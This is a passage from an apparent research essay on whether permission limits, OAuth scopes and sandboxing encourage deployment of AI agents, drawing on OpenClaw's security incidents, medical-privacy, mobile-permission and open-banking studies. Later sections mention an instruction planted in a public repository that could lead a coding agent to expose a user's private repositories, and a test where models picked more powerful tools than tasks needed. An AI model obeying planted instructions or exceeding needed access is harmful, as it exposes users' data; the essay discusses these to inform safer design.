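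Stars and forks measure attention rather than use. A star is a bookmark, which people rarely remove when they lose interest, and a fork is a copy of the code that its owner may never run. Neither shows how many agents are working or what they have access to. *OpenClaw 2.0 is here, ushering in the era of 'multiplayer' AI coding* (Franzen, 2026) reports, citing Google search data, that public interest fell well below its March peak. The fall might reflect the security news or only the end of a craze.

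OpenClaw's security problems were serious. The OECD's *OpenClaw AI Agent Faces Security Vulnerabilities and Corporate Bans* (2026), an incident record with an AI-generated summary, lists an authentication bypass, which can let someone in without valid credentials, and log poisoning, in which an attacker plants malicious text in the software's records. Cisco's researchers tested a third-party add-on and found that it sent data out without the user's knowledge. The OECD record, dated 16 February, already mentions bans by major technology companies, including Meta.

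China followed in March, after a surge in OpenClaw adoption across the country. Bloomberg Law's *China Moves to Curb OpenClaw AI Use at Banks, State Agencies* (2026) reports that government agencies and state-owned enterprises, including the largest banks, received notices warning them not to install OpenClaw on office devices. Several had to report existing copies for security checks and possible removal. China's National Vulnerability Database published security guidelines, and the central bank issued a separate warning about AI in finance, according to Tom's Hardware's *China bans OpenClaw from government computers and issues security guidelines*.

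People have delegated a lot to AI agents without good boundaries. Many were willing to give OpenClaw, then a new agent, access to their email, files and messages. Some disliked restrictions and complained when the maintainers tightened the limits on the agent's workspace. Fear did not limit deployment for these people, and a boundary mostly made the agent less convenient to use.

Organisations behaved differently, and had good reason to. An enthusiast who installs an agent at home gets the whole benefit and decides alone. In a company, the employee who wants the agent gets most of the benefit, but the IT department has to approve it and gets most of the blame if something goes wrong. One person's refusal may be enough to stop the agent. The agent can also expose customers' records, which the employee has no right to risk.

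Bans are better evidence for the premise than survey answers are. A company doesn't need to ban a tool that its staff find useless or too expensive, so a ban suggests that somebody wanted to use the tool and that fear prevented this. Price is an unlikely explanation in OpenClaw's case because its code is free, although users may still have to pay for a model to run it. But a company that bans OpenClaw might approve a competitor, and its staff would then use a different agent and delegate just as much. A ban also doesn't show that the company would lift it if the boundaries improved.

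OpenClaw's developers are now betting that stronger boundaries would lead organisations to deploy more agents. Version 2.0, released at the end of August, added stronger sandboxing, role-based permissions, approval controls and auditing. Franzen judged that its features increasingly answered the security concerns, "but not necessarily by default". A separate platform for organisations followed a month later. In the announcement, *OpenClaw Enterprise*, Lin (2026) wrote that deployment of persistent agents "remains limited", that organisations were asking for a stronger common standard of security and governance, and that most IT departments banned such platforms by default. The claim about "most" deserves some caution because Lin was introducing a product meant to solve this problem, although it was also an awkward admission for a project whose main asset was its popularity.

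Other companies have made the same bet. Palazzolo's *Nvidia, Startups Race to Make OpenClaw Safer to Use* describes a rush to sell "enterprise-ready" versions after the early security failures. As early as February, the founder of AI.com was promoting a secure version of OpenClaw that needed no technical skill, though Willison thought it looked like vaporware. Money spent on safer versions shows only what sellers expect buyers to want.

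The new releases could provide only an imperfect test of the premise, because version 2.0 also added a conversational interface for people who don't use a terminal, and cloud sessions that colleagues can share. If companies adopt it, the easier interface may be the reason. The enterprise platform's named pilots are at Red Hat and OpenAI, which both helped to develop it and so are not typical customers. OpenAI runs OpenClaw agents with full access to codebases and plugins. To test the premise convincingly, the developers would have to find organisations that had previously refused to use AI agents, offer some a version with the new boundaries and others an otherwise identical version without them, and compare how much work each group delegated.

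### What happened when US states protected medical records

No such test exists for agents, but the experience of US hospitals comes fairly close. From the 1990s, states passed different privacy laws while hospitals were deciding whether to buy electronic medical records. These laws might have encouraged adoption by reassuring patients, or discouraged it by restricting the exchange of records and so making them less useful.

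Miller and Tucker (2009), in *Privacy Protection and Technology Diffusion*, found that state laws restricting hospitals' release of health information reduced hospitals' adoption of electronic medical records by more than 24%. Their working paper (Miller and Tucker, 2008) covers 2,910 hospitals. It compares hospitals in states that required a patient's authorisation before a hospital disclosed records with hospitals in states that had no such law for hospitals. About half the states had such a law by 2002.

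In a simple regression, privacy laws were associated with slightly higher adoption. But states that pass such laws may also be richer or better educated, and so more likely to buy technology anyway. Miller and Tucker therefore looked for differences in the law that came only from residents' desire for privacy. They used the share of people who had signed up to the national "Do Not Call" list for telemarketers, and state opposition to Real ID, a federal scheme for checking identity documents. Neither is obviously connected to whether software benefits a hospital. With this correction, they estimated that a privacy law reduced a hospital's propensity to adopt by 27.0%. The estimate was statistically significant only at the 10% level, so its exact size is uncertain.

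Miller and Tucker attribute the fall to lost network effects. Electronic records are more useful if nearby hospitals can exchange them, for example when a patient arrives in an emergency room far from their usual doctor. In states without a privacy law, one more hospital with electronic records raised a neighbouring hospital's propensity to adopt them by 7.06%. In states with a law, the effect disappeared. Hospitals in those states also gave less attention to whether their software was compatible with their neighbours'.

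As a check, the working paper repeats the analysis for systems that monitor patients in intensive care, whose data hospitals rarely store or transfer. Privacy laws had no statistically significant effect on these systems, which is consistent with the laws doing harm by reducing data exchange, though the estimate was imprecise. However, people who dislike telemarketers may also dislike having their medical history on a computer, and hospitals may have responded directly to that dislike, whether or not there was a privacy law. The intensive-care check would not detect this, because few patients object to a heart monitor.

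In *The Impact of Privacy Regulation and Technology Incentives*, Adjerid and colleagues (2016) studied health information exchanges, the networks that separate providers use to share records. They used half-yearly data from 2004 to 2009, when states passed different combinations of privacy rules and incentives, usually funding. Their main model used fixed effects, which keep permanent differences between local health care markets, such as consistently better hospitals, from distorting the result.

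| State law | Effect on exchanges |
|---|---|
| Privacy rules without incentives | Fewer planned and operational exchanges |
| Incentives without privacy rules | No measurable gain |
| Incentives with privacy rules but no consent requirement | Little or no gain |
| Incentives with a patient-consent requirement | More exchanges, including a net increase of 11% in the propensity to have an operational one |

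The 11% comes from *Privacy Regulation Can Improve Technology Adoption in Health Care* (Simmons, 2016), a university announcement of the study. Bhattacharya's seminar summary, *Adjerid et al 2016*, gives larger increases for the same combination, 47% for exchanges in planning and 23% for operational ones. The two figures for operational exchanges probably differ because the 11% subtracts the loss that the privacy rules cause by themselves. Exchanges in states with this combination also reported less trouble from patients' privacy concerns, which suggests that the consent rule reassured people.

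This is close to the formal definition of complements. A consent requirement was a burden without funding, and funding achieved little without the requirement, but the requirement made the funding more productive. The flexible assembly lines in car plants followed the same pattern.

Both studies found that privacy rules without incentives slowed adoption, so they disagree less than their headline findings suggest. Miller and Tucker did not examine what happens when a state adds money, and they studied hospitals' decisions to buy record software, not participation in an exchange. The software could shorten stays and reduce paperwork even without exchange, so restricting exchange simply removed part of its value. An exchange exists only for sharing and needs patients' cooperation, so a rule that made patients more willing to take part could be worth its administrative cost.

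Later research is mixed as well. EHRIntelligence's *Can State Policy Levers Catalyze Health Information Exchange Use?* reports on a study of state laws from 2000 to 2019 that found data-protection policies had the largest effect of any group of policies, raising use of exchanges by 18%. *Opt-In Consent Policies*, a comparison of US hospitals in 2016, found that hospitals in states requiring explicit consent reported more regulatory barriers, especially the less technologically advanced hospitals. But the rules may not have reduced the volume of exchange at hospitals that already had good technology. Here too, organisations' reports of an obstacle did not reliably show how much it held them back.

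The laws that Miller and Tucker studied are most like a boundary that cuts an agent off from the systems that make it useful. For example, a purchasing agent that may not contact suppliers is safe but nearly useless. The consent rules are more like a limit that makes people willing to cooperate when the deployment needs them, such as a customer whose data the agent will handle or an IT department with a veto. Even then, the hospital results suggest that the limit helps only where the organisation already has a reason to deploy.

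The parallel is imperfect because the privacy laws were compulsory and protected patients, whereas a company usually chooses its own boundaries, often to protect itself. Hospitals had to pay for compliance and got only indirect relief, through calmer patients. A company worried about its own losses gets relief directly and can reject a boundary that costs too much. The hospital studies may therefore understate how much a well-chosen boundary would encourage a worried company. They are a better guide to what would happen if a regulator imposed the same boundary on every company, including those that were never worried.

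## How mobile permission systems changed demand for apps

A boundary can lead people to delegate more only if they notice it and take it into account. This is the second premise of the argument that boundaries speed deployment. Smartphones are a good place to test it because apps, like agents, work with their users' private data, and the phone's operating system limits what they can reach. An Android app without permission to send text messages can't send one, even if its developer wants it to. Google and Apple have several times changed how they show and set these limits, and researchers have studied what happened to demand for apps.

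### Accept everything or do not install

Until late 2015, Android users saw a list of the permissions an app requested just before they installed it. They could accept the whole list or cancel, so someone who wanted a torch app but didn't want it to read their contacts had to give up the app.

Kummer and Schulte (2018), in *When Private Information Settles the Bill*, used data on about 300,000 apps from Google's store in 2012 and 2014. They found that demand was up to 6% lower for apps that requested privacy-sensitive permissions than for apps with the same price and functions that didn't. The adjustment for price matters because cheaper apps requested more permissions, so users in effect gave up data in exchange for a lower price. Without it, the popularity of free apps could hide any dislike of their permissions.

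Apps that request many permissions might also be worse in other ways, so Kummer and Schulte compared free and paid versions of the same app. They also compared apps' download rankings on Android and on the iPhone, where Apple had a different policy on notifying users about permissions. Apps with sensitive permissions ranked worse on Android than on the iPhone, which suggests that the permission list itself deterred some users. The effect varied with the setting, and users were more cautious about health apps. But overall demand responded "very little", and in most cases a developer could not have built a business on selling a more private app for a small fee.

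One reason is that most people didn't read the list of permissions. Felt, Ha and colleagues (2012), in *Android Permissions*, surveyed 308 Android users online and watched 24 others install a coupon app on their own phones. In both groups, about 17% looked at the permissions. Another 42% of those in the laboratory didn't know the list existed, and two of them mistook the page for legal terms. Three people said they used to read the list but had stopped. About 90% of apps triggered a warning, so users learned very little from seeing one.

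Those who did read the list often misunderstood it. Only 3% of the online respondents correctly answered all three questions about what permissions allowed. Many errors were partial, and 53% of answers included at least one correct choice. But Android listed the permission to place phone calls under the heading "Services that cost you money", and 32% of those asked about it thought it let an app charge their credit card. Only 35% knew it allowed calls.

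Demand can still fall a little when most people ignore the permission list. If 17% of users read it and about a third of those cancel, installations fall by about 6%. In the laboratory, 20% of participants could describe a time when they had cancelled an installation because of permissions. The survey dates from 2011 and Kummer and Schulte's first data from 2012, when the same permission system was in place, so the two findings are compatible. However, nobody has shown that the lost installations came from people who read the list.

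Felt and colleagues suggest that an informed minority of users could protect others through reviews. In the online survey, 71% had looked at reviews before their last download, about four times as many as had looked at permissions. Six of the 25 people interviewed in the laboratory study had learned from a review what a permission meant or why an app requested it. If reviews do protect others, an app that requests too much could lose users who have never opened the permissions page.

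### Android 6.0 and the apps that waited

Android 6.0, released in late 2015, let people install an app without granting any sensitive permissions. The app had to request each one while it was running. A user could refuse to share contacts with a torch app and still use the light. A user who agreed gave the app continuing access, even though the dialog looked like a prompt to approve a single action.

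Google gave developers three years to adopt the new rules because Android ran on such a variety of hardware. Apple had imposed a similar change on all apps at once in 2012. During those three years, an app built for an older version of Android still worked on new phones and could still require users to grant all its permissions at installation. Developers who wanted users' data therefore had a reason to wait.

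Mayya and Viswanathan (2025), in *Delaying Informed Consent*, studied apps that delayed moving to the new permission system. They installed 13,691 popular apps on emulators, programs that imitate a phone, and detected exactly when each app moved. Apps that delayed lost downloads and received lower ratings, and frequent updates only partly made up for this. The losses were statistically significant, meaning they were unlikely to be due to chance, but they were not necessarily large. Apps were more likely to delay if they showed advertising or asked for more permissions than they needed.

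In an earlier version of the study, Mayya and Viswanathan (2019) explain that they identified over-asking by grouping apps with similar store descriptions and treating a permission as essential if more than 75% of a group requested it. Navigation apps, for example, need the phone's location but not its call log. Essential permissions had no effect on when an app upgraded, but apps that requested more non-essential ones took longer to upgrade. Apps that requested access to call logs or sound recording tended to upgrade later, whereas those that requested the camera tended to upgrade sooner. Mayya and Viswanathan attribute this difference to people being more comfortable with access when they can tell how and when an app uses it.

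These developers apparently expected users to refuse requests that made no sense. After upgrading, apps asked for 6% fewer non-essential permissions, or about one fewer for every six apps, and no fewer essential ones. This estimate compares upgraded apps with similar apps that had not upgraded, some of which may never have done so. When Mayya and Viswanathan compared them only with apps that upgraded later, the fall was about 1.6%, so developers became more restrained, but perhaps only slightly.

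Upgrading raised an app's average rating by only about 0.004 stars, and apps that upgraded late gained even less.

### Why the late apps lost downloads

Developers chose when to upgrade, so apps that upgraded late may have differed from those that upgraded early in ways that would have reduced their downloads anyway. For example, a developer whose app was already failing might have stopped maintaining it, or tried to collect as much data as possible from the remaining users.

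In the 2019 data, apps that upgraded had gone an average of 123 days since their last update, compared with 235 days for the others. Mayya and Viswanathan matched each upgrading app with a similar one that had not upgraded, which narrowed the gap to about nine days. But matching can't remove unmeasured differences, such as a developer's plans for the app.

They also tested whether apps that requested many sensitive permissions were slow to upgrade in general, and found that these apps moved readily to Android 5, which had no such restriction. The new permission rules therefore probably caused the delay. The test is imperfect because Android 5 gave apps more access to files and to records of which apps people used, so developers who wanted data had a special reason to adopt it. The test also helps explain only why apps delayed upgrading, not why they lost downloads.

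The store's ranking is a bigger problem for the second premise, because an app that ranked lower could lose downloads among people who knew nothing about its permissions. Google warned developers that delaying could lower an app's quality score and therefore its position in the store. NYU Stern's *To Upgrade, or Not to Upgrade?*, a summary of the published study, attributes the losses partly to the store making late apps less visible and partly to users noticing that they could not refuse permissions. According to Maryland Today's *For App Developers, Bad Behavior Doesn't Pay*, negative reviews also pushed late apps further down the store's list and reduced their downloads.

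If Google's penalty caused most of the loss, users may have cared little about the limits, and developers gained from adopting them mainly by avoiding that penalty. To find out, researchers would need to compare apps that adopted the limits late and were demoted by the store with those that adopted them late and were not.

### Which requests people refuse

Under the new system, users grant or deny a permission when an app requests it, which makes the request easier to judge. For *A Large Scale Study of User Behavior, Expectations and Engagement*, Cao, Xia and colleagues (2021) recruited 1,719 people in ten countries and regions to run a monitoring app on their own phones for 30 days. The app recorded about 36,000 permission decisions and sometimes displayed questions about a decision immediately afterwards.

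People denied 15.4% of requests that came without an explanation and 7.1% of those that came with one. They were more than twice as likely to deny a request they had not expected. Both patterns held after controlling for other factors, including country and attitudes to privacy. About 29% of those who called themselves privacy-sensitive still had low denial rates. They tended to predict more accurately what apps would request, so they may have agreed because they understood the reason for the requests.

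The benefit of explanations may be smaller than it looks, because some apps show their own explanation first and make the official request only if the user accepts. If the user declines, the operating system records no refusal. To measure this effect, the researchers captured the text of these screens and the buttons people pressed. The participants had also agreed, for $10, to let a research app monitor their phones, so they may have been less guarded than most people.

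A false explanation can also persuade users to grant access. Cao and colleagues cite an analysis of about 83,000 Android apps in which a significant proportion of the stated purposes were incorrect. Users can rely on the operating system to enforce a refusal, but they usually can't check why an app requests access. Asking at the right moment didn't make permissions easy to understand either. *Can Systems Explain Permissions Better?*, which drew on the settings of 4,636 Android users and surveys of 1,559 people, identified several common misunderstandings of the newer system.

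People's answers also depend on how an app asks. In *Nudging App Adoption*, Reeck, Posner and colleagues found, across six experiments and a field experiment with almost 595,000 people, that changing the order, colour and wording of choices made people much more likely to enable an app's features and finish setting it up. Combining several decisions about features into one choice also increased adoption. Even labelling a button "continue" rather than "continue without enabling" can affect whether people accept a feature, according to the American Marketing Association's *Nudge Nudge Wink Wink* (2023). None of these changes alters what the app can do with its access. Separate questions give users more control but add friction, so a developer who wants more users has a reason to bundle them again.

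### Labels that disclosed access without limiting it

Apple's privacy labels come close to an experiment that would test the second premise by giving two groups the same product and telling only one about its limits. Since December 2020, Apple has required developers to fill in a standard App Store label describing what data their app collects and what they use it for. The label does not prevent any collection. iPhone users could see it, but people looking at the Android version of the same app could not.

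*The Supply and Demand for Data Privacy* (Bian, Ma and Tang, 2023) compared the iPhone and Android versions of the 10,000 most downloaded apps. After an app's privacy label appeared, weekly downloads of its iPhone version fell by 14% relative to its Android version, and revenue from subscriptions and in-app purchases fell by 15%. The effect was 2.2 times as large for apps that collected data to track people as for apps that did not. The quarter of apps that collected the least data had no statistically significant fall in downloads. Popular, mature apps lost less, probably because they were harder to replace.

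This pattern could mean that people read the labels, but it could also reflect Apple's restrictions on tracking across apps. These began in April 2021, again only on Apple's own devices, and the data run until August 2021, according to UNSW BusinessThink's *How mobile app data privacy concerns impact firm performance*. Many developers find new users through targeted advertising. If the restrictions made these adverts less effective, iPhone downloads could have fallen even if nobody had read a label. Apps that track people may also depend most on targeted advertising, which could explain why they lost more.

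In *Impact of App Privacy Label Disclosure on Demand*, Garg and Telang (2022) found a much smaller effect. They followed the top 100 apps in each of 22 categories and compared their rankings in the 30 days before and after the label appeared. Free apps fell by about 0.5% in rank, so an app in 50th place would lose a quarter of a place. Rankings for paid apps did not change significantly.

Rankings are an imperfect measure of demand, because the order would stay the same if every app lost the same share of its downloads. A small fall in rank can also mean a large loss of downloads for an app near the top. But Bian and colleagues found that some apps lost far more than others, which should have changed the order. The 30-day comparison also left less time for the tracking restriction to affect the result. The 14% figure therefore probably overstates the effect of the labels alone.

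It is also unclear how carefully people read the labels. Free apps fell 0.49% in rank if they disclosed collecting data used for tracking, and 0.46% if they disclosed collecting data not linked to the user. Careful readers should have been much less concerned about the second kind. Some people may have reacted to a label's length rather than its contents.

### A prompt that most people refused

In April 2021 Apple began requiring apps to ask permission before tracking people across other companies' apps and websites. If the user refused, the app could not read the identifier that advertisers used to recognise the device. PPC Land, an advertising news site, reports estimates that 60% to 80% of users refused, and that the share of US users advertisers could track fell from 72.6% to 17.9%.

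These refusal rates are several times higher than those on Android, probably because people who refuse tracking can use the app as before, whereas someone who denies a map app location access loses directions. The tracking question was also fairly easy to understand. People clearly use a limit when it is simple and they lose nothing by using it, but these figures don't show whether having it led anyone to install more apps.

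Developers adapted in ways that weakened the protection. PPC Land describes a 2026 study by the economist Reinhold Kesler that followed about 584,000 Apple apps. The prompt increased the share of apps with an upfront price by only 0.071 percentage points relative to apps in Google's store, so few developers seem to have replaced lost advertising income by charging users upfront.

Data collection changed more. Among the apps that survived until 2025, the share that disclosed collecting data linked to a person's identity rose from 10.4% to 24.1%. Some of this increase is due to better reporting, because far more apps had privacy labels by then. But newer apps also collected more. In July 2025, 37% of the apps outside the original group disclosed collecting linked data, compared with 25% of those in it. Most of the apps outside the group had arrived after the prompt. The newer apps collected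 more contact information in particular, such as names and email addresses, which can help a company recognise someone without the advertising identifier.

Apple's limit worked as designed, since an app could not read the advertising identifier after a user refused permission. But users wanted not to be tracked, and the limit blocked only one way of tracking them. A read-only credential has a similar gap because it stops an agent from deleting a lease but not from disclosing its contents.

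### Disclosing access and limiting it

These changes combined disclosure and control in different ways.

| System | What users learned | Could they limit access and keep the app? | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Android's list at installation, until late 2015 | Every permission requested | No | Up to 6% less demand for apps with sensitive permissions |
| Android 6.0 | Each sensitive permission, when the app asked for it | Yes | Apps that delayed lost downloads, partly because of store rankings |
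| Apple's privacy labels, from December 2020 | What the developer reported collecting | No | Falls ranging from 14% of downloads to about 0.5% in rank |
| Apple's tracking prompt, from April 2021 | That the app wanted to track them | Yes, for one identifier | 60% to 80% refused; effect on downloads unclear |

Demand fell where users could see access but not limit it, which may be a good result. Huan Tang, who worked on the label study, says in a Wharton School business journal article republished by UNSW BusinessThink that people share data carelessly because they don't know what apps collect, and protect themselves once they find out. The shop owner with the weak refund cap likewise delegated less after an accurate check.

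The claim that boundaries speed deployment also requires people to delegate more in response to limits, and there is less evidence for this second premise. Android 6.0 should have attracted people who would have cancelled an installation under the old system, since they could now use a torch app and keep their contacts private. The late apps' losses are consistent with this, but users may have switched from late apps to early ones, which would have left total installations unchanged. Similarly, an AI company with good boundaries might win customers from competitors without increasing the total amount of work people delegate to agents.

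Bian and colleagues found a hint that limits and disclosure work well together. After the labels appeared, demand across 95 countries fell less where privacy laws were stronger and courts enforced them better. The researchers suggest that people in those countries already considered their data adequately protected. If so, legal limits reassured people who had just learned about an app's access. But countries with strong privacy laws differ in many other ways, so the comparison is weak evidence. Catherine Tucker found that clicks on personalised Facebook adverts doubled after users gained more control over their data. This evidence is more direct, although it concerns clicks rather than installations.

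### From apps to agents

The mobile evidence depends heavily on apps' needs being mostly known in advance. An Android developer lists every permission in a file packaged with the app, so reviewers can read the list and warn others, and researchers can compare it with the lists of similar apps. An agent that tidies an inbox on Monday and books a trip on Tuesday needs different access each day, and its needs may become clear only halfway through a task. If it asks for the user's bank statements, there may be no similar agents doing the same job to show whether that is normal.

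Users' expectations are also a less reliable guide to whether an agent's request is justified. A phone user can reasonably be suspicious when a torch app asks for contacts, but an agent may have a good reason to open a folder that its user had forgotten about. Refusing every unexpected request would block useful work, while getting used to accepting them would make users more likely to approve a harmful one.

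Asking for permission only once is a particular problem. In *User Interactions and Permission Use on Android*, participants watched slideshows of a mock app and predicted when it would use the microphone, location or contacts. They were much more likely to expect access after a related tap or click than in the background. Seeing the app use access after a tap or click did not lead them to expect it to use the same access later in the background. Agents do most of their work in the background, so someone who lets an agent read email to answer one message while they watch may not expect it to search the whole mailbox overnight, even though the permission covers both.

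In other respects, people may respond more strongly to limits on agents. Most of these studies concern privacy, and the harm from a leaked contact list is usually slow and hard to trace. If an agent deletes a lease or empties an account, its owner will probably notice. Companies also often have a security team that reads the permissions and can refuse the product, so a few informed people can decide for thousands, while a phone user who reads permissions mostly decides only for themselves. But the smaller losses of popular apps suggest that even informed buyers will respond less if they have no good alternative, as when all of a company's records are in one supplier's system.

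Some limits on agents don't depend on the task and can work much like mobile permissions. A company may not know which messages an agent will need to read next month, but it may already know that the agent should never make a payment or permanently delete mail. The supplier can state such a limit before the sale, and a reviewer can test it with a dummy account.

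## What OAuth scopes show about limited access in practice

A boundary makes delegation safer only if it removes access that the agent doesn't need. The third premise is that the boundaries people set in practice remove a lot of this unneeded access. Much of the evidence comes from OAuth, the standard that most large online services use to let one program act on a user's account in another. The Gmail permissions that could have protected the lease are OAuth scopes, and many agents get their access the same way.

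### How a calendar agent gets access

Suppose someone who keeps their calendar with Google asks an agent to find a free hour for a dentist's appointment.

1. The agent's app sends the user's browser to Google with a request that names the app and the scope it wants. Here it needs only the scope that shows when the user is free or busy.
2. The user logs in on Google's own page and sees a consent screen, which lists the access the app has requested. The user agrees or refuses.
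3. If the user agrees, Google issues the app a token, a long string of characters that the app attaches to every later request.
4. Google checks the token's scope each time. The agent can learn that Tuesday at ten is taken, but if it asks what the appointment is, Google refuses.
5. The token expires, typically after about an hour. Many apps also hold a refresh token, which they can exchange for a new token without asking the user again.
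6. The user can revoke the app's access in Google's settings. Google then rejects the app's tokens, and everything else on the account keeps working.

If the user had given the agent their password instead, it could have read every appointment, deleted the calendar and opened the email in the same account. Google would have had trouble telling the agent's actions from the user's. To end the access, the user would have had to change the password, which would also have cut off any other program using it.

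Even a broad scope therefore gives much less access than a password. The third premise, however, requires comparing the access a token gives with the access the task needs, and OAuth does much worse on that stricter comparison.

Expiry also protects users less than it appears to. Li, Tian and Jin (2026), in *OAuthHub*, report that most providers end an app's access only if the app hasn't used the data for six months, and that a few never end it. An agent that checks the calendar every morning would keep its access until the user revoked it.

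### Open banking and the end of password sharing

British banking has switched from passwords to limited access on a large scale. Budgeting apps used to ask customers for their online banking passwords, log in as them and copy the figures from the page, a practice known as screen scraping. Open banking replaced this with interfaces built for software. The customer approves the connection at their own bank, which gives the company a token to read account data or start a payment. The company never sees the password. The system went live on 13 January 2018 under an order from the competition authority, according to TechRepublic's *UK Open Banking Celebrates 8th Anniversary With 16M Users* (2026).

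Use of open banking has grown quickly since. The *Open Banking Impact Report* from Open Banking Limited, which oversees the system, reports that one in 17 consumers and businesses used it in March 2021 and one in five in March 2025. Joachim's *Open banking in 2025 now part of the UK's everyday financial life* counts 12.1 million user connections at the end of 2024 and 16.5 million a year later. For June 2026, Open Banking Limited reported 18.81 million connections and 40.16 million payments. The number of people is lower than the number of connections. Open Banking Limited's *API Performance Stats* explains that someone who uses open banking through two banking brands counts as two connections.

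This growth doesn't show that limited access persuaded people to connect, because some of the connections presumably belong to people who had already been sharing their passwords and whose app changed its method. These users may have had little choice, since companies came under pressure to switch. TLT's *Financial services regulation round-up* (2019), a law firm's summary, records an instruction for companies to move to the new interfaces as soon as possible where banks offered them.

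A lot else changed at the same time. According to a timeline from Open Banking Limited, the tax authority began accepting open banking payments in 2021, banks had to support a new kind of recurring payment from 2022, and Amazon joined in 2026. Payments rose from 25 million in 2021 to 68 million in 2022. In 2021 three-quarters of users were sharing account data, but by July 2025 about 55% were using the system for payments, according to figures republished by NoCash. Someone who pays a tax bill from their bank account would probably never have given the tax authority their bank password, so the end of password sharing can't explain why they joined.

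The reform also required banks to let authorised companies connect, whereas a bank could try to block screen scraping. The Payments Association's *The state of open banking payments in the UK in 2026* calls legislation "fundamental" to the system's growth. Zhang and Xu's model of agents on platforms supports a similar arrangement, in which the platform must admit any agent that meets verifiable requirements. The British figures are consistent with that arrangement working, but they can't separate the effect of limiting companies' access from the effect of guaranteeing it.

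Fraud affected 0.013% of transactions between March 2024 and September 2025, compared with an industry average of 0.045% for bank transfers. But a system that carries many tax payments would have less fraud than ordinary transfers even if its controls were no better.

### The 90-day rule

The evidence that friction slowed open banking is stronger. Under the original rules, customers had to log in again at each of their banks every 90 days, or the company using their data would lose access to it. Finextra's *FCA boosts Open Banking by removing 3-month re-authentication requirement* reports a trade association's estimate that companies lost 20% to 40% of customers at that point. The Paypers' *The detrimental impact of SCA and 90-day reauthentication* cites industry data from 2020 that put the loss at 13% to 65%, depending on the type of business, and attributes most of these losses to technical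 problems and customers' habits rather than to dislike of the service.

The companies that supplied these figures wanted the rule removed, so the estimates may be high. Still, it's hard to think of another reason for so many customers to leave on day 90. If 30% left at every renewal, only 24% would remain after a year, although customers who had renewed once would probably be more likely to renew again.

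In November 2021, the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), the UK's financial regulator, announced that customers would no longer have to log in with their bank every 90 days, but the company using their data would have to ask them to confirm their consent. This is much easier for customers with several banks. It is also a weaker check, because the company asking for consent profits from the access.

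Another obstacle was that some banks made companies connect through websites designed for customers, which many companies found difficult to use. The FCA's *PS21/19* (2021) gave banks 18 months to provide dedicated interfaces for personal and small-business accounts, and the regulator said that screen scraping would not count as one. The two obstacles came from how often customers had to repeat the login and from poor software, and both could be avoided while still limiting access.

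The recurring payments that banks had to support from 2022 show how narrow a workable permission can be. Open Banking Limited explains that the customer agrees in advance how much a company may take in a given period and when the permission ends. A purchasing agent with such a permission could not get round the cap by splitting one large payment into forty small ones, at least through that account. The limits evidently haven't made the payments useless. In June 2026 customers made 7.73 million of them, 6.7% more than in May, while single payments fell by 1.2%. However, one month is weak evidence, and the count covers only "sweeping", which moves money between a customer's own accounts.

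### Why scopes end up broad

Few services offer permissions that fit the task so closely. Li and colleagues installed 62 apps from Google's marketplace and compared the permissions each one requested with those its description implied it needed. They judged that 50 requested too much. They had no access to the source code, so they may have missed some genuine needs, but two researchers labelled the apps independently and then resolved their differences.

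Apps request more access than they need partly because the available scopes are too broad, so even a careful developer may have no way to request less. A travel service that wants to read flight confirmations has to request access to all of a user's email, because Gmail has no suitable narrower scope. Google did add a calendar scope that shows only when a user is free or busy, but it would struggle to add a narrow scope for every app, since one needs receipts and another needs hotel bookings. A provider that changes its scopes also has to keep old apps working.

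Developers also have reason to ask early for access they may need later. Each new request sends users to another consent screen, where some will give up. Zoom asks to read and write a user's Google calendar at installation, although it could wait to request write access until the user schedules a meeting. A calendar agent's developer would also be tempted to ask for write access early.

Consent is often all or nothing. A user who wants Zoom to read their calendar but not change it may have to accept both permissions or refuse both. Android users faced the same choice before late 2015. Google lets users untick some permissions, but developers can still make their apps require them.

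Most apps also have access at times when they don't need it. Of the 62 apps, 36 needed data only when the user did something, 7 needed it only once, at installation, and the other 19 needed it on a schedule. With an ordinary token, an app can fetch data whenever its developer likes, and the user usually can't see when it does. Agents that work overnight have a better reason for standing access than most of these apps.

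Li and colleagues built a tool that filters data on the user's own device before passing it to an app. They tested it on 500 emails and 97 calendar events of their own, using filters written by student programmers. The tool held back 96% of the emails and 97% of the events, and the apps didn't need any of the withheld data to function. The sample was small, but it gives some idea of how much needless access a scope can allow. Filtering added about 0.2 seconds to a request on a laptop and 0.8 seconds on a phone.

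People say they would refuse narrower requests less often. In a survey of 100 people, the share who said they would probably refuse Zoom's request fell from 42.5% to 12.0% when the app asked only for the calendar data it needed. Refusals fell by 56% for Uber and by 78% for Notability, a note-taking app. This supports the view that limits encourage delegation, but the survey probably exaggerates the effect. Respondents first answered questions about what the permission meant, which made them think about it, and they weren't actually installing an app. On their own phones, people refuse far fewer than 42.5% of requests.

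### One GitHub token

*Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa, 2026) gives the example of a coding agent that a user connects to GitHub using a "classic" token with the "repo" scope. The agent can then use about 40 tools, including 16 that can write, in every repository the user can reach.

An agent asked to summarize the open issues in one repository needs only two read-only tools there. If the user can reach 50 repositories, the agent needs two of roughly 2,000 combinations of tool and repository. The token is still a boundary, since it gives no access to the user's email or bank account, but it barely limits what the agent can do within GitHub.

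Access that a task doesn't require can do harm. In one reported attack, someone planted an instruction in a public repository that could lead an agent to copy the user's private repositories into public view. GitHub also offers fine-grained tokens, and one that let the agent read only a single repository would have stopped the attack.

But the user's next task might be to fix a failing build, which requires write access, and the one after might involve another repository. With fine-grained tokens, the user would have to create or change a token each time. The classic token takes a minute to set up and doesn't need changing for later tasks, so it's easy to see why someone would choose it. Agents with broad access don't necessarily limit themselves to what a task needs. Parkinson and colleagues cite a test of 544 scenarios in which 6 of 11 models chose a more powerful tool than necessary more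 than 30% of the time.

### How well scopes describe what tools do

To choose a narrower scope, a user would also need to know what it allows. Scopes often come in broad levels such as read, write and admin, but the user may care whether a tool can delete data, send messages or spend money.

In an August 2026 test, Yan had three people label 120 agent tools with everything each tool could do, judging from its name, description and inputs. A method modelled on OAuth assigned each tool to a read, write or admin scope and listed the actions that scope covers. This list matched the full human labels for only 16.7% of the tools. A language model given the same information matched 72.5%, and a search for words such as "delete" matched 43.3%.

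| Method | Full set of actions correct | Main action correct |
|---|---|---|
| OAuth-style scope | 16.7% | 75.8% |
| Keyword search | 43.3% | 78.3% |
| Language model | 72.5% | 90.0% |

The scopes did far better at identifying a tool's main action, so their errors were mostly about secondary actions. For example, "write" would cover both a tool that edits a draft and one that also sends it. Yan devised the three levels for the test, and a service with more specific scopes would probably score higher. Many of the tools were deliberately ambiguous or high-stakes, which made the task harder for every method. Yan had also used 20 of the tools to refine the model's instructions, and the model scored 69.0% on the other 100.

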